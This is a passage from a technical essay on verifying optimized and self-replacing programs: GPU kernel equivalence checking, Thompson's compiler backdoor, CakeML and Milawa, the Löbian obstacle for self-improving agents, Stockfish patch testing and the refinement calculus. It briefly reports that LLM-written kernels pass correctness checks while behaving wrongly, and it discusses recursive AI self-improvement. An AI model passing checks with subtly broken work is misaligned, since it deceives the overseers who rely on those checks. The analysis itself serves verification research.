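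Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel should support such inputs, even if its developers never meant it to, because it is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, and that module defines what the kernel must do. Without this test, the failure rate falls to 8.7%.

They also ran tests that do depend on a tolerance. The failures they found across both kinds of test included:

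| Failure | Share of kernels to which the test applied |
|---|---|
| Wrong handling of NaN or infinity | 34.2% |
| Wrong values on varied inputs, such as very large or very small numbers | 23.6% |
| Failure when the input has a different size | 18.1% |
| Running totals kept in 16 bits instead of 32 | 13.8% |
| Different results on repeated runs | 4.9% |

One matrix multiplication returned its result in the same memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. It appeared four times as fast as the reference because it didn't allocate new memory.

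Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted but their verifier rejected. They judged 16 to be clearly broken and 8 to be wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and excluded the other 7 as out of scope. Like KernelBench's check, their verifier consists of tests, so a kernel that passes all of them could still be wrong.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a softmax error that shows why tests should use lists of several sizes. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, by dividing e^x for each number x by the sum of these exponentials. Suppose a kernel processes four numbers at a time and fills any empty places with 0. For the list (0, 0, 0), the extra 0 adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, so each result is ¼ instead of ⅓. The kernel should fill the empty place with −∞, which adds nothing to the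 sum. Tests that use only lists of four or eight numbers miss this error because those lists leave no empty places.

### Why exact equality is the wrong requirement

A proof that f = f′ would rule out all these errors, but it would also rule out most useful GPU optimizations. Computers store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of additions therefore matters:

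- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

GPUs are fast because thousands of threads work on parts of a calculation at once. Optimizations change which thread adds which numbers, and in what order. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that an optimized kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit. The optimized kernel's result may even be more accurate, like the second sum above.

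Driscoll and colleagues instead prove that two kernels would give equal results if computers used real numbers and never rounded. Their tool, Volta, runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for each output. It then puts the formulas in a standard form and compares them.

For example, FlashAttention computes softmax after subtracting the largest number, M, from every input. For two numbers, the first output is:

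- e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)) in the simple version
- e^(x₁−M) / (e^(x₁−M) + e^(x₂−M)) in the optimized version

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so Volta accepts the replacement.

The two versions can still behave differently on a real machine. If both inputs are 100, e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The simple version gets infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, while the optimized version correctly returns ½. This optimization is an improvement, but Volta's proof would equally allow someone to replace the optimized version with the simple one. Volta also treats conversions between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers as having no effect. It would therefore miss running totals kept in 16 bits and wrong handling of NaNs, which are two of the common failures in Shah and Shrestha's table.

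For code where rounding matters, Ye and colleagues suggest proving that the relative error between f(x) and f′(x) never exceeds some bound. But someone has to choose the bound, and if it is too loose, an agent could drop behaviour that callers need.

### What Volta can check

Volta is particularly useful for finding data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location while another is using it, so the result depends on their timing. A kernel with a race can pass thousands of tests and then fail on a newer chip. Volta tries only one order of threads, but Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order reveals no race or deadlock in a kernel Volta accepts, every other order gives the same formula. They checked the proof's central lemma in the proof assistant Agda. Volta found races in three of the seven kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three relied on a kind of synchronization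 that NVIDIA had since removed.

Volta also verified kernels written by language models. One, for an image-processing operation called convolution, ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version and took 46 seconds to check. Volta also proved that three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code were equivalent to a simple reference.

Volta requires the sizes of all inputs to be known in advance, and it can't check kernels that branch on the data. It doesn't support square roots, which many neural networks use to normalize their values. It also checks only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way. The convolution has 302,500 output columns, which the kernel divides into blocks of 128, so the last block has only 36. An error in filling the rest of that block, like Sarkar's softmax error, could escape the check.

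### Tensor programs and distributed training

Other tools compare programs at a higher level, as sequences of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. *Mirage* (2024) describes a superoptimizer that searches for better ways to combine these operations and divide them among kernels, blocks and threads. It checks candidates on random inputs, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding.

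Random tests are much stronger in this setting. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree on at most 10 of every 10,007 inputs modulo the prime 10,007. The chance that they agree on three independent random inputs is at most about one in a billion. Mirage extends this idea to programs with division and a limited use of exponentials. The method doesn't cover ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, so Mirage's developers built a separate checker that uses a solver. A person has to describe the properties of each new operation for that checker. In the 2024 version, the developers treated the random check as sufficient during the search and planned to add a stronger check for the final program.

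Training a large model requires splitting its tensors across many processors, which can introduce more mistakes. Suppose two processors each handle half of the terms in a matrix product. Each gets a matrix of the right size, but the values are wrong until the processors add their results. A program that omits this addition may still run without an error message.

TrainVerify, which Lu, Miao and colleagues published in 2025, checks for such mistakes before training. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), TrainVerify proves that the plan for distributing the work is mathematically equivalent to a reference description of the model. It handles very large models by verifying the plan in stages and shrinking the tensors. Other tools, including Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, compare the graphs of operations using equality saturation.

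## Can an optimizer or a proof checker be replaced by its own improved version?

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so that it can translate its own source code. GCC's developers use this to build each new version. Suppose S is the new version's source code and C₀ is an older compiler:

1. C₀ compiles S, which gives C₁. It has the new optimizations to offer, but C₀ generated its code, so it may run slowly.
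2. C₁ compiles S, which gives C₂. It does the same work as C₁, and its own code now benefits from the new optimizations.
3. C₂ compiles S, which gives C₃.

C₁ and C₂ come from the same source, so they should translate S in the same way. C₂ and C₃ should therefore be bit-for-bit identical, and GCC's build process reports an error if they differ. The compiler has sped itself up only once. Like the Futamura projections, the process reaches a fixed point, so a fourth round would produce the same file again.

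### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a weakness of self-compilation in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He changed a C compiler in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password, and when it compiled a C compiler, it added both changes. He could then restore the compiler's original source code, and the altered binary would still add the changes to every C compiler it compiled, so nobody could find them by reading the source. Comparing C₂ with C₃ wouldn't help either, since both files would contain the changes.

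David A. Wheeler later developed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile S. The resulting program then compiles S again. If nobody has tampered with anything, the final file is identical to C₂. Thompson's changes would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler made them too.

The attack matters for verified compilers because a proof about source code doesn't cover a binary that some other compiler made from it. CompCert's users, for example, have to trust the OCaml compiler.

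### How CakeML compiled itself inside a theorem prover

CakeML's developers closed this gap by running their compiler inside HOL4, the theorem prover in which they had verified it. There the compiler is a mathematical function, compile, and they combined three theorems about it:

1. For every program p, compile(p) behaves as p does, unless it runs out of memory.
2. A particular CakeML program, COMP, computes the function compile.
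3. compile(COMP) = B, where B is a particular string of machine-code bytes.

HOL4 proves the third theorem by evaluating compile(COMP) with its own inference rules. By the first theorem, with p as COMP, B behaves as COMP does, so B computes compile. The result covers the binary that people run, and no other compiler could have added anything to that binary. A version of Thompson's attack would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem. This is possible because HOL4 runs on an unverified compiler, but it would be much harder than adding a password.

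An improved CakeML compiler needs new versions of all three theorems, and HOL4 checks them as before. The optimizer changes and the checker doesn't.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a system that replaces the checker as well. Milawa is a theorem prover modelled on ACL2, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. Provers of this type take large steps, such as simplifying a whole formula with hundreds of rules, and don't output a detailed proof that a simple program could check. Davis wanted to know in advance that such a prover could be trusted. Using the prover to confirm its own trustworthiness would be "like asking someone 'Do you ever lie?'", so he began with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps of logic.

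A user can define a new checker and tell Milawa to switch to it. Milawa does so only if its current checker has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim:

*If the new checker accepts anything as a proof of a formula φ, there is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts.*

A proof that the original checker would accept must exist, but Moore stresses in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate it, and it may be too large for any computer to hold.

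For example, the original checker, called Level 1, needs three lines to get from "A or B" to "B or A":

1. A ∨ B, which is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, which is a basic rule.
3. B ∨ A, by the cut rule: A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C together give B ∨ C. Here C is A.

The Level 2 checker accepts this shortcut and 25 others as single steps. For each shortcut, Davis wrote a function that builds the long version and proved that Level 1 always accepts the result. It follows by induction that every Level 2 proof has a Level 1 counterpart.

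Davis wanted to get to Level 11, which accepts whole sequences of rewriting and case splitting as one step. But a Level 1 proof of Level 11's fidelity was far too large to construct, and so was a Level 2 proof. Milawa therefore switches ten times. Each checker in this table was installed after the one before it had accepted the proofs:

| Level | What the checker accepts as one step | Theorems | Proof size (billions of conses) |
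|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple logical shortcuts | 4,188 | 18.5 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 815 | 8.0 |
| 4 | Groundwork for simplifying goals | 991 | 19.1 |
| 5 | Chains of equalities | 1,071 | 9.3 |
| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 402 | 3.3 |
| 7 | Splitting and tidying up the cases | 749 | 0.9 |
| 8 | A recorded series of rewrites | 1,059 | 6.8 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 2,475 | 1.5 |
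| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 616 | 60.6 |
| 11 | Any sequence of Milawa's techniques | 1,169 | 2.7 |

A cons is a pair of values, the basic unit of data in Lisp. The count includes repeated parts every time they occur, so the files are smaller than you would expect from the count, at 8.4 gigabytes in total. The Level 2 figures include 3,674 theorems that provide general groundwork.

Davis checked the proofs with several Lisp systems on different computers, in case one of them had a fault. The fastest complete run took 19 hours on a laptop, and the slowest took 13 days. Some systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

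### What Milawa gained from switching

Davis measured the gains by trying to prove the same theorem at every level. The theorem was about the part of Milawa that calculates values, such as 120 for the factorial of 5. At Level 1, the attempt ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes. The Level 2 proof took 8.3 billion conses and nearly nine hours to check, while the Level 11 proof took 27 million conses and less than three minutes.

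However, finding the outline of the proof took about 350 seconds at every level. Milawa searches with much the same methods throughout, and a new checker mainly lets it write proofs in less detail. On another theorem, the search became about three times as fast. A Gödel machine is supposed to improve its proof search, and switching checkers helped Milawa's search much less than its checking.

The fidelity claim doesn't guarantee any improvement. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, note that Milawa could safely switch to a checker that accepts no proofs. In Davis's test, checking time rose from 2,816 seconds at Level 4 to 3,120 seconds at Level 5.

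Some of the speed came from changes inside the checkers that preserved their results. Milawa has a slow rewriter, which records every step so that a simpler program can check it, and a fast one that keeps no record. Davis proved that they always produce the same result, which let Levels 9 and 10 use the fast one. The Level 8 checker was also re-examining the same list of assumptions at every step, so he wrote a version that skips a list it has just examined, and proved that it gives the same answers. With this change, Milawa could check its largest proof, of 19.6 billion conses, in under 20 minutes.

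These improvements came from Davis, not Milawa. He first worked out the whole argument in ACL2, with about 11,600 lemmas, and chose the levels by measuring which steps made the proofs long. At Level 6, one attempted proof reached 78 billion conses because the same case split kept spreading through it. He moved the case split into a function that the prover could leave unexpanded, which shrank the proof to 0.76 billion conses. Milawa then used his plan to find the detailed proofs and wrote them out for the lower levels to check.

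### Soundness down to the machine code

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after a switch Milawa runs a compiled version of that function. If the Lisp system compiles it wrongly, the theorem doesn't apply to the program that runs. To address this, Davis and Myreen built Jitawa, a Lisp system for Milawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. It includes a compiler because Milawa has to compile each new checker at runtime.

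HOL4 proofs show that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core follows the logic, and that Jitawa runs the core correctly. Together, they imply that Milawa prints only true statements or stops with an error, whatever input it gets and however often it switches checkers. The theorem would also hold if Milawa always stopped with an error, but Milawa made all ten switches on Jitawa without one. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal model of the processor and about 200 lines of C that allocate memory.

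Davis had written Milawa's core to be obviously correct, but the proof revealed two small mistakes that everyone who read the code had missed. One let Milawa accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. The proof didn't uncover any way to derive a false statement.

### Löb's theorem

Milawa's checkers are compared only with the original checker, which doesn't establish that what they accept is true. A system that tried to prove that everything it accepts is true would be limited by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that for any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic, if T proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ.

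The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if T proves ψ, then φ". Such sentences can be constructed in arithmetic.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it proves ψ. From these two facts T gets φ. Hence, if T proves ψ, it proves φ, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
2. Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 1, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is ψ. So T proves ψ.
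3. By step 1, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. More generally, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ itself.

This causes trouble for agents that try to build successors. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

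Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor that works the same way. The agent knows that its successor will depart from the fallback only if T proves that another action is no worse. To conclude that the action is in fact no worse, the agent needs the principle "if T proves that an action is no worse, then it is no worse" for actions that it can't yet foresee. If T proved this principle for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

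One way around it is to use a series of systems. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. Fallenstein also found an endless series of sound systems in which each one proves that the next is reliable, but only for certain statements, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", where a computer could in principle check each moment separately.

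Adding an axiom to T that T is trustworthy doesn't work either, because it would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the practical danger with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Waiting therefore seems fine, but every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

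### Does an equivalent replacement avoid the obstacle?

A replacement that does exactly what the old program did seems to avoid these problems. If a new checker accepts the same proofs as the old one, the system can install it without any guarantee that the proved statements are true. Milawa's fidelity claim is weaker than equality. It is that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the original checker has a proof of φ, which also leaves open whether φ is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of comparison.

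I think Milawa confirms this argument, within limits.

When Level 11 accepts a proof of φ, Milawa adds φ to its list of theorems because its core is programmed to do so. It never derives φ from a statement about what is provable. The original logic still has to be sound, but people only had to establish that once, from outside the system. Davis argued for it in ordinary prose, and Davis and Myreen proved it in HOL4, which has a stronger logic. All ten switches use the same logic, and a hundred more could too, whereas the agent that starts with T₇ needs a weaker system after every rewrite.

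The same reasoning applies to the rest of an agent's code. If the old and new programs choose the same action after every observation, and speed makes no difference, they have the same expected utility, whatever its value. But this only compares the new program with the old one, so it can't show that running the old one was a good idea. Fallenstein and Soares instead compare a successor with a simple fallback.

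A Gödel machine has a harder task because it must prove that switching is strictly better than not switching. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it can't prove its own proof system consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a "proof" for any policy, including the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any change is better than no change. This seems to affect even Schmidhuber's subroutine that runs twice as fast, since saving time wouldn't improve the result of a machine that would have done as well as possible anyway. A system could instead require a proof of equality and a measured speedup, as Ye and colleagues do.

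If a system accepts changes that are merely no worse, the procrastination problem returns. The system could install an equivalent successor, which installs another, and so on, without ever getting to its actual work. As in the faulty derivation that ended with id(x) = id(x), every equality it proved would be true, but the result would run forever. Designers can prevent this by limiting how much time the system may spend rewriting itself before it has to act.

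A replacement that passes Milawa's test can't prove anything that was unprovable in the original logic. Level 11 proves more in practice only because the Level 1 proofs wouldn't fit in any computer. If a system adds a stronger axiom or builds a successor that chooses different actions, a comparison with the old checker is no longer enough, and the Löbian obstacle applies again.

### From CakeML to self-replacing systems

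Ramana Kumar worked on both verified compilers and this obstacle. He helped develop CakeML and verified the core of a theorem prover for higher-order logic designed to run on it. A self-modifying system would need both a verified prover to check a proposed replacement and a verified compiler to compile it.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar added a principle to HOL4 that lets a user conclude φ from a proof that φ is provable. It doesn't contradict Löb's theorem because it assumes the existence of an extremely large infinite set, which HOL4's own logic can't prove. They also developed an extension for verifying systems that can replace themselves, and this extension needs an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. The principle works in HOL4, but their paper didn't present a working system that used it to replace itself.

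### Optimizing the Lean compiler

Ye and colleagues propose that agents should optimize the Lean compiler with proofs, which would improve the system that their own rewrites run on. They present this as a direction for research and haven't built it. Much of the compiler and the standard library is written in Lean, so agents could work on that code as they do on other Lean programs.

The library is the easier target. Lean already lets programmers register a theorem f = g so that the compiler uses g wherever a program calls f. One proved rewrite of a common list function could therefore speed up every program that calls that function, including parts of the compiler.

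Requiring equality severely limits changes to the compiler's own passes. If an agent proves that a new pass equals the old one as a function, the new pass must output exactly the same code, so programs may compile faster but won't run faster. To replace a pass with one that generates better code, the agent would need a theorem like CompCert's and a formal semantics for the generated code. Lean's equality check alone doesn't provide these.

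The compiler is also in the trusted base of every speedup the agents have already proved. A mistake in it could affect every program it compiles, including later versions of the compiler, whereas a mistake in an ordinary function affects only the programs that call it. Agents that worked on the compiler would therefore need something like CakeML's bootstrap, which makes the theorem apply to the binary that actually runs.

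## How much can a system gain if its behaviour may not change?

A self-optimizing system that preserves its own behaviour can only produce what its first version would eventually have produced. Let opt(p) be the faster equivalent that an optimizer opt finds for a program p. Given its own code, the optimizer produces opt′ = opt(opt). Because opt′ is equivalent to opt, opt′(opt) = opt(opt) = opt′, which is the fixed point that GCC's build process checks for. The system can also optimize opt′ instead of the original code, and may find further improvements. But opt′(opt′) = opt(opt′), so the old optimizer would have found the same improvements, only later.

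In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It would grow exponentially only if they kept reinvesting the interest. Similarly, a compiler that recompiles itself "speeds itself up once, but never makes any further improvements".

### The size of a single gain

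In 1998 Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He assumed that optimization made programs about four times as fast, and that researchers had worked on it for 36 years. In *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), Scott ran the test Proebsting had suggested, and the results supported the estimate. In the popular version of Moore's law, computers double in speed every 18 months, which is a factor of 4,096 over 18 years. Proebsting concluded, in a remark quoted in the same paper, that making programmers more productive might be a better goal for language research.

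The estimate is rough. Computational Complexity (2015), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that some code optimizations later move into hardware, so they aren't credited to compilers. Progress also varies between languages. On one small Racket benchmark, 17 years of compiler work made the program 15.7 times as fast, a doubling of speed every 4.3 years.

Amdahl's law limits what an improvement to one part can do for the whole program. If a part takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the program becomes

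1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If the part takes 20% of the time, doubling its speed makes the program 1.11 times as fast, and removing it altogether makes it 1.25 times as fast. This is why AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, and why Ye and colleagues' applications sped up by a factor of only 1.120 on average.

Amdahl's law doesn't limit the total gain, because the optimizer can go on to improve the other 80%. But the optimizer has to find improvements in most of the program before the whole becomes much faster.

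### New algorithms

Proebsting's estimate is about compilers, which rarely replace a program's algorithm. An equivalence proof allows such a replacement, and the gain can then grow with input size. To sort a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons. Merge sort makes at most about 19 million, roughly 13,000 times fewer. For a billion items, the factor is nearly nine million.

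Such gains can also run out. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case, because it has to distinguish between all the possible orders. After switching to merge sort, an optimizer can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most about 2.5%. For many other problems, nobody knows how close the best algorithm is to the limit, so another large gain might be possible.

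### Spending the time saved

A system can also use the time it saves to do more work. Suppose a compiler searches for better code until it runs out of time. Making the compiler faster lets it search more, so it may produce better code, including for itself.

Yudkowsky worked through a version of this in 2008, in which the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. If the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, the second round brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. On this assumption, the total would grow without limit only if the first round at least doubled the compiler's speed. Even proportional returns are optimistic for a superoptimizer, since searching for programs one instruction longer can take about 350 times as long.

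The feedback is stronger if computing speed limits the work. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would make little difference, perhaps shortening the 18 months between doublings to 17. A commenter objected that modern chip design depends on heavy computer simulation. Yudkowsky then imagined engineers who were software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in speed would take them 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within three years. He called the scenario unrealistic, and physical limits would eventually end it. But it shows that growth can accelerate even if the engineers' minds only become faster. They can learn without any change to their software, because they keep getting new experimental results.

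AI research may be closer to this case than chip design was in 2008, because its experiments run on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

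The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old code, and Anthropic fixes these checks in advance. Anthropic doesn't require a proof of equivalence, so some of the speedups might depend on changes in behaviour that the checks miss, as happened with many of the GPU kernels that Shah and Shrestha retested.

Anthropic warns that the factor of 52 depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it isn't a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all had the same task. Even if training code became 52 times as fast, research wouldn't necessarily speed up as much. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck since Claude began writing more of the company's code, and describes this as an example of Amdahl's law.

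### When search stops at a deadline

If a system acts when its time runs out, making it faster can change its decisions. A chess program, for example, examines as many positions as it can in the time available and then plays the best move it has found. Let m(x, N) be the move it chooses in position x after N steps of search. An optimizer can make each step faster and prove that m(x, N) stays the same for every x and N. But the faster program completes more steps in the same time, so N increases. If N rises from 1 million to 1.2 million, the program may choose a different move.

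The proof still establishes that the new program plays as the old one would on a faster computer. To conclude that it plays better, its designers also need some reason to think that more search helps.

The designers don't need to know much if the program can wait without penalty. It can then stop after a million steps, play the same move as before and leave the remaining time unused, so it can do at least as well as the old program, provided it uses the extra steps only when they help. But if it always searches until the deadline, the designers have to assume that extra search does no harm on average. Schmidhuber's argument for the faster subroutine depended on the same assumption.

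In 1979 Dana Nau proved that this assumption fails for a large class of games. Looking further ahead in these games makes a program's decisions worse, which researchers call game-tree pathology. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that:

- The player to move always has two moves. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Otherwise it is lost.
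- At the depth where the search stops, 61.8% of positions are won for the player to move, and each position's result is independent of the others. With this percentage, the share of won positions is the same at every depth.
- The program's evaluation of a position is wrong 10% of the time, and these errors are also independent.

If the program evaluates the current position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose it looks one move ahead, where a move is a move by one player. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program wrongly rates the lost position as won if it misjudges either of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In a won position, it is wrong only about 7% of the time. The average error rate over all positions is 11.7%, and it rises to 14.1% if the program looks two moves ahead and to 19.3% if it looks four ahead.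 A faster search step would make this program worse by letting it look further ahead, even with a perfect proof that the step was equivalent.

Nau later found that the pathology disappeared in a similar game where neighbouring positions tended to have similar values. Chess is more like this game, since a player who is a queen ahead usually stays well ahead after one more move. Extra search can still make a chess program switch from a good move to a bad one, so its benefit is an average that people have to measure.

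### Stockfish's two kinds of patch

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess players in the world, have measured how much it gains from more thinking time. They express strength in Elo points, where a lead of 73 points means scoring about 60% against an opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. In games with a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, or about 73 for each doubling, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*.

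One of Stockfish's optimizations gives a similar figure. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network, whose first layer adds up a row of numbers for each feature of the position, such as a piece on a certain square. A move usually changes only a few features, so Stockfish subtracts their old rows from the previous total and adds the new ones. The numbers are integers, so the total is exactly the same as if Stockfish had added up all the rows again. When the developers turned this shortcut off, Stockfish examined 0.70 million positions per second instead of 1.29 million and lost about 68 points.

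The Stockfish project treats changes to speed differently from changes to play. *Creating my first test* requires contributors to run a benchmark that searches from a fixed set of positions and reports the total number of positions examined, for example 4,190,940. This total is the patch's signature. The last line of the patch's description must give the new signature or state "No functional change".

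Normally, a patch that changes play has to pass two series of games against the current version. The first uses short games, with ten seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the second uses the longer games described above. According to Stockfish's FAQ, measuring such small differences in strength typically takes tens of thousands of games.

The developers use a sequential probability ratio test, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* reports that virtually all top engines now do so. Recent short tests compared how likely the results would be if the patch gained two Elo points with how likely they would be if it gained nothing. Testing stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one assumption as under the other, and the patch passes if the two-point gain is the more likely one. For a simplification,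 the developers only have to show that it probably doesn't weaken play. Even so, one patch that removed a few terms from a formula needed 38,008 short games and 91,232 long ones.

A simple speedup doesn't have to be tested in games. It should be around 0.5%, and the contributor has to show that the gain isn't random noise and also appears on other machines. More complex speedups have to pass the same games as other patches, since they make the code harder to maintain.

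An unchanged signature suggests that the program still behaves the same, but does not prove it. *Engine Strength Testing*, a guide for developers of chess programs, says a change that leaves the benchmark's output the same is only "likely to be non-functional". Even if the developers proved that the new search step was equivalent to the old one, they would still have to measure how much strength the extra speed adds.

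That gain is hard to predict. For speedups of up to about 5%, Stockfish's rule of thumb is that each 1% adds 2.10 Elo points in short games and 1.43 in long ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113* (2025) lists a patch that made the program 5.4% faster on one processor without changing the search. By that rule, the patch should gain about 11 points in short games, but it won 6,132 and lost 5,845 of 23,168 such games, which corresponds to a gain of only about 4.

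Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-0940* (2025) describes another patch, which reduced the time spent waiting for memory. It passed a test with several threads but failed the ordinary short test after 109,824 games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1636* (2026) lists a third patch, which kept the signature at 2,344,696. It made the program about 1.3% faster on one type of processor but had almost no effect on another.

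Changes to how Stockfish plays have brought much larger gains. In the longer games, Stockfish 14, released in 2021, needs about 16 times as much time to match Stockfish 17, released in 2024. Some of that difference comes from speedups, but at Proebsting's rate compilers would take 72 years to make a program 16 times faster. Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in very fast games, even though the network made each evaluation slower. No equivalence proof could have justified adding the network, because the network evaluated positions differently.

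## Can refinement extend proof to changes that alter behaviour?

A proof can cover a change in behaviour if somebody has first written down which behaviours are acceptable. The refinement calculus is a set of rules for constructing such proofs. Ralph-Johan Back began developing it in 1978, and Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris arrived at similar rules in the 1980s. *Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) explains that the calculus treats specifications and programs as the same kind of object. A programmer can therefore turn a specification into a program piece by piece, and each intermediate mixture of the two has a precise meaning.

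### Weakest preconditions

The calculus builds on an idea that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1975. For a program S and a condition Q on its final state, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with Q true. For example:

- wp(x := x+1, x > 5) is x > 4.
- wp(S; T, Q) is wp(S, wp(T, Q)), because S has to reach a state from which T is certain to achieve Q.
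- If a program may do either S or T, its weakest precondition is wp(S, Q) *and* wp(T, Q), because both choices have to work.

A program S′ refines S, written S ⊑ S′, if wp(S, Q) implies wp(S′, Q) for every Q, which means that S′ guarantees everything that S guarantees. If S also refines S′, the two have the same weakest precondition for every Q, so they are equivalent.

### Two searches that return different answers

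Suppose that callers need any position at which a key k occurs in a list a. Positions run from 0 to n−1. Morgan would write this specification as

p:[k occurs in a, a[p] = k]

It means that if k occurs in a, the program must finish with a[p] = k and may change only p. According to *Principles for Verification Tools* (2014), such a statement stands for the most general program that links the two conditions.

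The old program searches from the front and returns the first match. The new one looks at both ends of the list and works inwards. If the list is (4, 2, 7, 9, 7) and the key is 7, the old program looks at three numbers and returns position 2. The new one looks at two and returns position 4.

The programs aren't equivalent, and neither refines the other. For this list and key, wp(old, Q) is true and wp(new, Q) is false when Q is "p = 2", and the reverse is true when Q is "p = 4". But both programs refine the specification. The specification guarantees a postcondition Q only if k occurs in the list and Q holds for every position where it does. Each program returns one of those positions, so each guarantees Q too.

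The old program couldn't have served as the specification here. Suppose a program always finishes and always gives the same outcome, o, for a given input. Any refinement must also guarantee o for that input, so only equivalent programs refine it. To allow new behaviour, somebody has to write a specification that is looser than the old code.

### Deriving the new search

Morgan's basic calculus has one law for each way of building a program. We can use these laws to derive the new search. Two extra variables, i and j, mark the ends of the part still to be searched. Let I be the condition "k occurs somewhere from i to j", and let E be "a[i] = k or a[j] = k".

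1. The law for sequences splits a task in two at any condition we choose. We choose "I and E". This leaves i, j:[k occurs in a, I and E] followed by p:[I and E, a[p] = k].
2. The law for choices turns the latter into "if a[i] = k, set p to i, otherwise set p to j". In the "otherwise" case a[i] isn't k, so by E a[j] must be.
3. We split the other task at I, which gives i, j:[k occurs in a, I] followed by i, j:[I, I and E].
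4. The law for assignments lets us achieve I by setting i to 0 and j to n−1, because k occurs somewhere in that range.
5. The law for loops turns what remains into a loop that runs until E is true. Its body has to keep I true and reduce some whole number that can't fall below zero. If neither end holds k, then k lies strictly between them, so we can add 1 to i and subtract 1 from j. The number j − i falls by 2 and can't become negative, because k still lies in the range.

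The result is:

```
i, j = 0, n - 1
while a[i] != k and a[j] != k:
    i, j = i + 1, j - 1
if a[i] == k: p = i
else:         p = j
```

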